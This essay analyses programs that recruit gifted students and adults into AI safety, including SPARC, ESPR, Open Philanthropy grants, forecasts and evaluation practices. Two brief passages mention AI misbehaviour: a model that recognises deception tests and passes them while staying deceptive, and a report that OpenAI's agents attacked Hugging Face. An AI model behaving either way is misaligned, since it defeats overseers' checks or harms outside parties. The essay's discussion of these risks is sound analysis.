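In June 2012 the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published two short posts about recruitment. It hoped to host a team that would develop "Friendly AI", advanced AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012) says members would need to be about as good at mathematics as a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because the work would require a lot of new mathematics. They would also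 need to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, and committed enough to turn down hedge funds and Google. The institute conceded that the number of such people on Earth "may be very close to 0".

The institute therefore planned to create some. Mathematical ability seemed harder to change than the other qualities, so the plan started there:

1. Find people with enough mathematical ability.
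2. Teach them about AI risk and rationality.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed.
4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and hard-working of those.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best.

A commenter who had won a medal at an international science olympiad objected that medals do not select for altruism or commitment. Of the commenter's former teammates, the two they still knew about were studying medicine "to make money". The commenter suggested a much lower bar for mathematics, since the olympiad would supply fewer than 500 candidates a year.

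Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten able mathematicians is altruistic enough, one in ten is trustworthy enough and one in ten is committed enough, and that these qualities are unrelated. A pool of 500 would contain an average of 0.5 people with all three, while a pool of 10,000 would contain ten. The institute could answer that commitment can be taught, which would improve the odds in the smaller pool. If the work required olympiad-level mathematics, most of the extra people in the larger pool couldn't do it.

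In the same discussion, one of SPARC's organisers defended the use of contests, writing that they miss most people of similar ability but produce far fewer false positives than almost any other indicator available before research careers begin. This claim is about identifying mathematical ability, not predicting who will become an AI safety researcher. In another reply, someone asked whether anyone knew a better predictor of "raw math ability" than olympiad results, the Putnam competition for undergraduates, or an early 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT. Using early SAT scores is very close to SMPY's method, but the reply doesn't mention SMPY or any other study.

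The companion post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), gives three reasons for recruiting early: young people are more open to radical ideas, have not yet settled into careers, and are better at inventing new mathematics. Commenters doubted the third reason. One cited a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, which puts the peak of mathematicians' productivity in their late 20s or early 30s, but also recalled other studies in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive. Even a peak at 30 would be as good a reason to recruit doctoral students as to recruit 16-year-olds.

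Another commenter asked whether a new camp would be better than Ross and PROMYS, which had very good teachers, long experience and much more money. The institute could let the existing camps teach mathematics and approach their students a few years later. The reply was that Ross and PROMYS don't teach what the new camp would teach and "don't put these young students into contact with us". Nobody in the exchange cited data on what Ross or PROMYS alumni went on to do. The institute evidently wanted a camp mainly to draw able students toward its concerns, which is the third premise of the recruitment argument.

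### SPARC and ESPR

The new camp was the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), which first ran for eight days in August 2012. It was run with help from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills and was then splitting off from the Singularity Institute. Critch's *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop* describes a camp for students with top national rankings in mathematics competitions, with former olympiad contestants among the organisers. The staff wrote directly to many of the students they wanted to attend.

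*Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) reports that by 2018 SPARC lasted two weeks and took 30 to 35 students, most of them prizewinners at mathematics or computing olympiads. The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), partly modelled on SPARC, is a two-week workshop for about 40 mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19.

Like Ross and PROMYS, SPARC is small and selective, and some of its alumni return as staff. Ross students spend six weeks on number theory, whereas SPARC's staff want to teach things that students can use in the rest of their lives. In *Things SPARC*, Chen recalls technical classes on subjects such as Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. He also recalls classes on posture, on working out why one avoids exercise, and on expanding one's comfort zone, which in his year included climbing trees.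 In 2017 SPARC made half its classes optional. The staff also set aside time for one-to-one conversations, which they thought often affected students more than the classes did.

SPARC seems to have taught more about AI over time. Its 2012 plan was to hold no classes on existential risk but to interest students in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In 2016 and 2017 it held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk. It also had guest speakers from OpenAI, Dropbox, Quora and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

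SPARC's director, Yan Zhang, told Davey that staff introduce students to effective altruism without pushing them to join, and that the camp officially aims to produce leaders in any field, including medicine and law. *SPARC applications are now live*, written by a participant, says that SPARC originally tried to interest mathematics students in effective altruism and AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) but has since broadened its focus.

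Zhang also said that SPARC had tried admitting excellent writers and original thinkers from outside mathematics, with consistently good results, because "they bring something that the Math Olympiad kids don't have". This is one director's impression, published by the Future of Life Institute, which was helping to pay for the camp, but Zhang had taught both kinds of student. If he is right, a search based only on mathematics contests would exclude some of the people SPARC found most valuable.

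### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded SPARC $304,000 over two years in May 2016. The camp's entire budget the year before had been about $90,000. In Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016), the staff say they based the grant largely on their good opinion of several instructors and of the program. They hoped students would learn about effective altruism and the issues it prioritises, including risks from advanced AI. They also wanted to free the instructors, most of them unpaid, from organising rooms and travel.

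The staff say on the page that SPARC's impact was difficult to assess, because the camp had existed for only three years and its students were still in high school. That was reasonable in 2016, but their plans for follow-up would not have helped much. The five questions they list for later concern a new logistics manager and the camp's success in raising money from companies, and none is about what the students went on to study or do.

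Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in January 2018 with $560,000 over two years, according to *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2018) by Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy's renewal page gives almost the same reasons as before and refers readers to the 2016 page for more. In August 2022 SPARC received another $700,000 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* (2022).

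The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) began as an eight-day pilot called EuroSPARC. Open Philanthropy gave $120,000 for the pilot as part of a larger grant, described in its *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality* describes a further $340,000 over two years. After ESPR became independent of the Center for Applied Rationality, Open Philanthropy gave it $510,000 over another two years.

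If SPARC still took 30 to 35 students in 2022, that year's grant came to at least $10,000 per student for a two-week camp. PROMYS spends about as much per student on a six-week program. But SPARC's grants have also paid for alumni events and staff, so not all of this money went to the camp.

### The 2021 call for proposals

In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals to grow the community of people working to improve the long-term future. It particularly wanted programs for people aged 15 to 25 who seemed promising, for example because they were "unusually gifted in STEM, economics, philosophy, writing, speaking, or debate". These criteria were much broader than those of the 2012 search for olympiad-level mathematicians. One suggested project was a free two-week summer school in Oxford, similar to SPARC and ESPR but more explicitly about the long-term future.

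The call recommends selecting high-school students by olympiad participation, high standardised test scores or competitive awards, much as a talent search or the Research Science Institute does. But it cites no research on how well these criteria predict later work. The call, the 2012 posts and the 2016 grant page cite neither SMPY nor alumni figures from the older camps. SMPY's results would have given some support to using test scores to find future researchers, but they would not have supported the hope that high scorers would choose AI safety.

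Open Philanthropy relied instead on its own survey of about 200 people. On average, respondents first encountered effective altruism or related ideas at 20, and about 25% had done so by 18. They thought the best age to encounter them would have been 16, on average. Many said that hearing about the ideas before university would have helped them plan their studies. Several said that SPARC and ESPR had helped them and that they would recommend the camps to similar people.

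The call acknowledges that some other high-school projects had reported less success, but argues that these were less targeted and so are weak evidence about programs for carefully chosen students. That may well be right, since a talk to a whole school will mostly reach students with no interest in the subject. But the evidence that targeted programs do better consisted largely of those "several" respondents. The call also encourages programs that could eventually reach "hundreds to tens of thousands" of people a year. The top 1% of an American year group is only about 40,000 people, so a program that reached tens of thousands would have to be much less selective than SPARC.

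Open Philanthropy called outreach to teenagers a sensitive area. It warned that programs could put young people in environments where they had bad experiences, and asked for staff who would respect students' intellectual autonomy.

### Who answered the 2020 survey

Eli Rose, who ran the survey for Open Philanthropy between September and November 2020, writes that staff mostly invited people whom they or their advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. They favored people who had entered the field fairly recently. In all, 217 people responded. Rose calls the survey "primarily data about success stories" and says it captures very little about people who started on this path and left it, or who never started.

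The survey started with people in or near the field and asked how they got there, so it can't give a conversion rate, the share of a camp's students who go on to work in the field. Measuring that requires starting with everyone who attended. The survey could at best give a rough idea of coverage, the share of people in the field who attended a camp.

SPARC had probably taught around 250 students by the end of 2019. Suppose five survey respondents credited it. If they were the only alumni in the field, 2% of SPARC's students would have entered it. If Open Philanthropy had reached only one in five of the alumni in the field, there would be 25 of them, or 10% of students. The second case is plausible because a student who was 16 at SPARC in 2016 was only 20 at the time of the survey, and few 20-year-olds would have been well known to a funder's advisers. The survey could therefore have understated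 what the camps achieved. Both percentages would also include alumni who would have entered the field without the camp.

The call gives no exact number, only "several". The survey team published only the ten highest-scoring influences on each measure because, according to Open Philanthropy, it feared that publishing low scores would make some organisations look worse than the evidence justified. As a result, outsiders cannot compare the camps with cheaper ways of reaching people. Open Philanthropy could also see who gave each answer, so some respondents may have hesitated to criticise projects it funded.

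The respondents' preference for age 16 has a similar weakness. They liked the ideas enough to build careers around them, so it is unsurprising that many wished they had found them sooner. Someone who heard the same ideas at 16 and was put off would not have received an invitation to respond. Even these respondents were more often negative about organisations associated with rationalist ideas than about others. Rose doesn't single out the camps, but SPARC's partner, the Center for Applied Rationality, is associated with those ideas.

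The survey is better evidence for recruiting at university than in high school. When respondents listed in their own words what had most increased their expected impact, they named effective altruism groups more often than anything else. University groups accounted for 65% to 75% of the impact they attributed to groups. Only 9% of respondents had first heard of the ideas at 16 or younger, partly because few projects had tried to reach high-school students.

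### More money and less evaluation

In 2022 Claire Zabel, who led this area of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, expected her team to spend more time on projects for high-school students. Her *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* reports that the team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. The team had also started to spend less time evaluating proposals, partly because the survey and other research suggested that its earlier grants were bringing in promising people at a reasonable cost.

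The seven grants to SPARC and ESPR add up to about $2.7 million, less than 5% of what the team committed in 2021 alone, so a long evaluation of the camps may not have seemed worthwhile. It would also have been slow, because the camps are so small. But asking every former student what they were doing would have cost very little and given the funder the conversion rate, which its survey could not provide.

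SPARC's next grant was much smaller. Good Ventures' *SPARC — General Support* (2024) records an "exit grant" of $180,000 in August 2024. Funders use this term for a final payment that gives an organisation time to find other money. The page gives no reason for the exit. A funder might leave because a program has disappointed it, its priorities have changed, or it thinks other donors will take over, so the decision is weak evidence about whether SPARC worked.

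### Books for olympiad contestants

Organisers have also tried a much cheaper way to reach the same teenagers. In 2012 the Singularity Institute planned to send *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of academic essays, to lists of bright students. One commenter warned that this would look like spam and make the institute seem like cranks. Another thought a book from Oxford University Press would make a respectable impression, and said they themselves would at least glance at any book that came in the post.

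A later gift caused more argument. In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on AI safety and other long-term risks, recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to winners at two mathematics olympiads. The book is a very long fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a private donor paid for the books before the charity that oversaw the fund had decided whether to approve the grant.

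Critics pointed out that the novel has little explicitly to do with effective altruism and that more relevant books cost much less than $43 a copy. They also saw no evidence that this was among the best uses of $28,000. A defender replied that the aim should not be to recruit the winners into the effective altruism community.

The low price is a better defence. A $43 book costs less than a two-hundredth of a $10,000 camp place, so the books could be good value even if they influenced hardly anyone. Without a follow-up, though, nobody can tell whether they influenced anyone. Olympiad results are public, and Agarwal and Gaule traced the careers of thousands of contestants, so a donor could send books to a randomly chosen half of the medallists and look everyone up ten years later. With about 650 books, which $28,000 would buy, such a study could detect only a fairly large effect.

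## Where the comparison with AI safety holds and where it fails

Finally, the recruitment argument assumes that the programs find the abilities AI safety needs and that those abilities mature in time to matter. Neither SMPY nor the camps were designed to test this, so most of the evidence comes from AI safety organisations and forecasts about AI.

### Problems with checkable answers

Camp teaching resembles research in some ways. A Ross student may spend days salvaging a false statement, which ordinary schoolwork rarely requires. Counselors spend whole summers finding gaps in other people's arguments, a skill AI safety also needs. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) names AI safety as a promising source of jobs for mathematicians. Etingof and Gerovitch know this age group well because they help run MIT's PRIMES program.

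At a mathematics camp, somebody can usually check the answer, and a counselor can point out a hole in a student's proof the next day. If a researcher trains a language model not to deceive its users and the model passes every test for deception, either the training has worked or the model has learned to recognise tests. The researcher has no known answer to check against, and being good at proofs may not help much in finding out which explanation is right.

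The most direct recent evidence on what AI safety organisations lack comes from MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new researchers. In the last quarter of 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors, so even organisations with money to spend tend to hire people who need little supervision.

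The table lists the shortages they described alongside what a mathematics camp might contribute. The second and third columns rest partly on judgment.

| Shortage | What a mathematics camp contributes | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers who can mentor | Some practice, for students who return as counselors | Years of research |
| Research taste, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing | Conjectures and open-ended problems, mostly in well-understood mathematics | Projects that can fail |
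| Engineers who can work on large codebases | Very little | Usually years in industry |
| People who manage research and projects | A little, through counseling | Experience of running things |
| Policy staff who know how government works | Almost nothing | Internships and jobs in government |

The camps have most to offer on research taste, which MATS Research calls perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. When interviewed, technical organisations mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Most expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, because AI would be running more of the experiments.

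The interviewees also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures consistent with this. By mid-August 2026, coding agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 days for every day of human work, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what they produced. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene.

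MATS Research calls its findings a synthesis of impressions, and it interviewed few people in governance. A reader asked how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up, and the reply was that nobody had formally checked. Still, MATS raises money to train new researchers, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage of senior ones.

If the AI safety field has until 2040 to do its work, a defender of early recruitment could make a good argument that a field that stops training beginners will have no senior researchers to act as mentors by then.

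### Aged 22 in 2031 or 2035

A child who takes an above-level test at 13 in 2026 will turn 22 in 2035, and a 17-year-old who attends a camp in 2026 will turn 22 in 2031. This delay matters a great deal in AI safety, unlike in most sciences, where there will be just as much research to do in 2035. Forecasts relevant to AI safety differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different things.

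OpenAI says that by September 2026 it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. The 2028 date is OpenAI's target for its own product, not an independent forecast.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It calls this the arrival of an "automated coder". In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast is mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's is mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians were late 2029 and early 2032.

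The slowest forecast is for the most demanding milestone. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in general forecasting, say 2047.

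Suppose a recruit can do useful work from age 22 until one of these milestones arrives, and that an adult recruited now can start in 2027. The number of useful years is then easy to work out:

| Year of the milestone | Tested at 13 (starts 2035) | Camper at 17 (starts 2031) | Adult (starts 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2039 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 2050 | 15 | 19 | 23 |

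The assumption that the teenagers start work at 22 is generous. If they need a doctorate and finish it at 27, each loses five working years, and the camper has any left only in the last two rows.

Years per person are only part of the comparison, because adults who apply to an AI safety program are more likely than teenagers at a camp to end up in the field, but also more likely to have entered it without the program. In an invented example, 50 of 100 adults in a program go on to work in AI safety, and 40 of them would have done so anyway. Of 100 teenagers at a camp, 10 go on to work in AI safety, and none would have otherwise. Each program adds ten people to the field.

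| Year of the milestone | Years added by 100 teenagers | Years added by 100 adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | 30 |
| Equal chance of 2030 or 2050 | 95 | 130 |
| 2050 | 190 | 230 |

The adults are ahead in every row, but only slightly if the milestone is far off. If 45 of the 50 adults would have entered the field anyway, the adult program adds only 115 years with a 2050 milestone, and the camp is clearly better. With a 2030 milestone, the camp adds nothing, however good it is. The choice depends on the forecast and on how many participants would have entered the field anyway, which nobody has measured.

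Short forecasts also make speed more valuable. Getting an adult into the field a year sooner gives them three useful years instead of two if the milestone arrives in 2030, but only 23 instead of 22 if it arrives in 2050.

Someone who believes the short forecasts shouldn't completely dismiss teenagers, though, because half the probability falls after the median date. A third forecaster in the August update from AI Futures Project (2026) puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. By these figures, the 13-year-old has about a 20% chance of reaching 22 before an automated coder exists, and the camper has about a 36% chance if the probability is spread evenly between the two dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%), so on that forecast both would very probably start in time.

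The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, but companies and governments may slow it down. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Longer pauses would give young recruits more time.

Human work on safety does not have to end at any of these milestones. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision, and governments will presumably still need staff who understand AI after companies stop needing programmers. Some of the most important decisions could come after 2030. But if the interviews by MATS Research are right, beginners, including someone who is 22 in 2031, will find it hardest to contribute then.

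*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, finds that every group of experts has shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years, and that no group's forecasts seem especially reliable. These findings are a reason to spend some money on both ages, but they probably don't justify spending most of it on 13-year-olds.

### When AI can do the mathematics

Early recruiters wanted olympiad-level mathematicians because they expected AI safety to require a lot of new mathematics. AI systems can now produce some new mathematics. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that leading models struggled with arithmetic three years ago and nearly matched the best high-school contestants last year. In 2026 they began to solve problems that had been open for decades.

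The First Proof project gives AI systems unpublished research problems and has expert mathematicians grade the answers. According to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?*, the best systems solved a few in February 2026, six or seven out of ten in June, and nine out of ten in October. In September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model had taken 88 hours to solve a version of a famous problem about fluid flow. In October it released 722 papers, and by the middle of the month it had withdrawn three and revised 14.

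Researchers have found places where the written proof about fluids and its computer-checked version don't fully match, though they have not shown that the result is wrong. Etingof and Gerovitch note that a list of successes omits the number of failed attempts and the amount of computing power and human guidance involved, but they write that AI models can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no help.

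Mathematicians disagree about what this means for them. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" surpass professional mathematicians at what they currently do. Yu Deng, another of that year's medallists, expects AI to work out technical details while people come up with new theories and frameworks. Tsimerman doubts that AI will remain unable to build theories, because people used to say the same about contest problems and then about research.

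In the wider debate, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief and anger in the profession, while Slijepcevic believes that mathematicians are better placed and more needed than ever (*Letter to young mathematicians*, 2026). Both sides have a stake in the debate. Tsimerman has joined OpenAI's safety team, and Slijepcevic is a professor who also runs a company.

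Mathematical talent matters to a recruiter both as a signal of general ability and as an input to the work, and AI affects the two differently. Pocket calculators ended the need for people who could add long columns of figures, but a six-year-old who understands fractions is still likely to be unusually bright. Similarly, a supervised SAT at 12 still reveals something about a child, even though a chatbot could get every question right. It is less clear that a high score will still predict papers and patents. SMPY's members produced theirs when people had to find every proof and invention themselves, and high scorers may have less of an advantage once machines do much of that.

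Research papers have lost more of their value as a signal of ability. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that universities stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence and give more weight to talks, discussion, oral examinations and collaborative work. A camp or fellowship that admits students based on a finished project should probably do the same.

AI seems likely to make skill at solving well-defined problems abundant, including in safety research, since OpenAI expects its automated researcher to work on safety too. The results of 2026 support Tsimerman on this point more than they support the optimists, but they provide less evidence about choosing problems. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports on an October lecture in which Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. If he is right, a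 camp meant to prepare researchers should spend more time on choosing questions and less on contest techniques.

Etingof and Gerovitch say that some young people are having second thoughts about going into mathematics. These people are adults or nearly so, many have already shown what they can do, and they have a new reason to consider other fields. Tsimerman says he is using the publicity from his medal to direct people into AI safety. A recruiter looking for mathematical ability may find more of it among graduate students worried about their future in mathematics than among 13-year-olds, and would avoid a nine-year wait.

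### The sponsor's aims and the student's

A Ross student who becomes a surgeon has still learned to write a proof, which is what the program promised. A funder who wants AI safety researchers gets much less from the surgeon, so staff at a program with such a funder have a reason to care which career a student picks.

Recruiting for AI safety at a camp may make the teaching worse. Staff who want students to choose the field may dwell on the importance of the problem and skip the case against the career, such as the prospect that the field will have little use for beginners in 2031. Recruiting could also damage trust. Parents send a 16-year-old away for weeks because they trust the staff to act in the child's interests. If they learn that a funder is counting recruits, they may stop believing even good advice, and camps that don't recruit could suffer too.

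Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals illustrates the problem, although it included a request that staff respect students' autonomy. Open Philanthropy guessed that young people would be more open to new ideas because they have "fewer preexisting commitments", but a critic could cite the same fact as a reason to be careful with them. Open Philanthropy also suggested a $20,000 scholarship for undergraduates, with essays and interviews to identify applicants who were genuinely interested in effective altruism, though applicants who need the money have a reason to claim that interest.

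The usual reply is that teaching people about a problem leaves them free to ignore it. Anyone who teaches a subject hopes some students will take it up. It would also be odd to keep teenagers away from arguments about a technology that will affect most of their lives. One exchange that could not reasonably be called manipulation took place at a press conference in July 2026, when a reporter from a high school asked the new medallists what they would tell students who were anxious about AI. Tsimerman said he didn't think the profession would survive in its present form, and Deng disagreed.

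The reply works well for teaching in which students hear people disagree and nothing depends on which side they take, but not when money, status or an invitation to return depends on having the right career plans. A camp can avoid most of this problem by naming its funder and purpose in the application form, inviting speakers who think the field is misguided, and deciding on financial aid without asking about careers. One test is whether the staff would be content with a student who understood the arguments and went to medical school. A camp that passes will probably recruit fewer people, but those it recruits are more likely to have decided for themselves.

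### What AI safety programs measure

AI safety programs should be able to measure their results more easily than the camps can. PROMYS must wait ten years or more to learn whether a 16-year-old earns a doctorate. A fellowship for adults can check within about 6 to 18 months whether its fellows have found jobs in the field or published research, and much of this information is public.

So far the programs have made little use of this advantage. An evaluation specialist new to AI safety checked what 17 talent programs had published by 2026. By then the field had spent at least $70 million on such programs.

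| What the program had published or done | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with rejected applicants or any other group | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

MATS publishes more about its alumni than most programs do. In its alumni survey, which had a 46% response rate, 78% of respondents said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the program. But 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field without help.

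People who run the programs raised several objections. One was that MATS mainly tries to get people into the field sooner, whether or not they would have entered it eventually. That is a real benefit if AI timelines are short. It is also measurable, since programs can record how long rejected applicants take to find a first job as easily as they can for fellows.

MATS also objected that its mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, so assigning places by lottery could drive away the best mentors when the field may have only a few years left. That is a fair objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to looking up applicants whom a program narrowly rejected two years ago, which takes none of the mentors' time.

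Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, a training program, objected to comparing applicants just above and below the admission line. The three best people in a group of 15 may matter more than the other 12 combined, and the comparison doesn't measure the program's effect on those three. The specialist answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the program. Neither had data. The objection seems right, within limits, because a study of near misses can help a funder decide whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, but it can't settle whether the program should exist.

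A program might also be useful without changing anyone's career, by saving employers from sorting through hundreds of applicants. Asking hiring managers what they would otherwise have spent on this would give a rough value for the benefit. Coefficient Giving has reportedly assessed MATS in detail but has not published the assessments, so outsiders can't tell how it weighed such benefits.

In response to the criticism, ML4Good soon published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application, and said it would try to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

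Better record-keeping still would not show whether the recruits made AI safer. A doctorate or a patent is an achievement that researchers can count. A job in AI safety is a weaker measure because someone equally good might otherwise have taken it. Researchers also disagree about whether training models on human ratings of their answers, a standard technique, has helped or harmed safety. Two programs could therefore place the same share of recruits in safety jobs but differ in whether they improved safety.

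### Practices to copy

Several practices of the older programs, and of researchers who study such programs, would work in AI safety with little change, whichever forecast is right.

1. Judge applicants partly on a sample of the work. Ross does this with its problem set, and a safety program could similarly give applicants the messy results of an experiment and ask what they would try next. Because of AI, they should answer under supervision or defend their answers in an interview. Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship.

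2. Keep track of the applicants who just missed a place. This requires little more than storing the ratings, asking on the application form for permission to use them in research, and checking later what people are doing. Raters should write down their criteria and keep to them, or a score of 7 in one year may mean something different in the next. Most programs are too small to learn much alone and would need to pool their records.

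3. Let people in at several ages. An early search misses most of those who later succeed, and many of the people AI safety organisations say they need are already in mid-career. A funder could send books to olympiad contestants, run short courses for students and pay experienced engineers or civil servants to switch, without making any of these a condition for the others.

4. Follow everyone for a long time, including those who leave the field. SMPY still surveys people it tested in the 1970s. An AI safety program could look up its applicants after 18 months, five years and fifteen years. If the short forecasts are right, the first check will be the only one that comes in time to change anything, so a program should plan it before the next group arrives.
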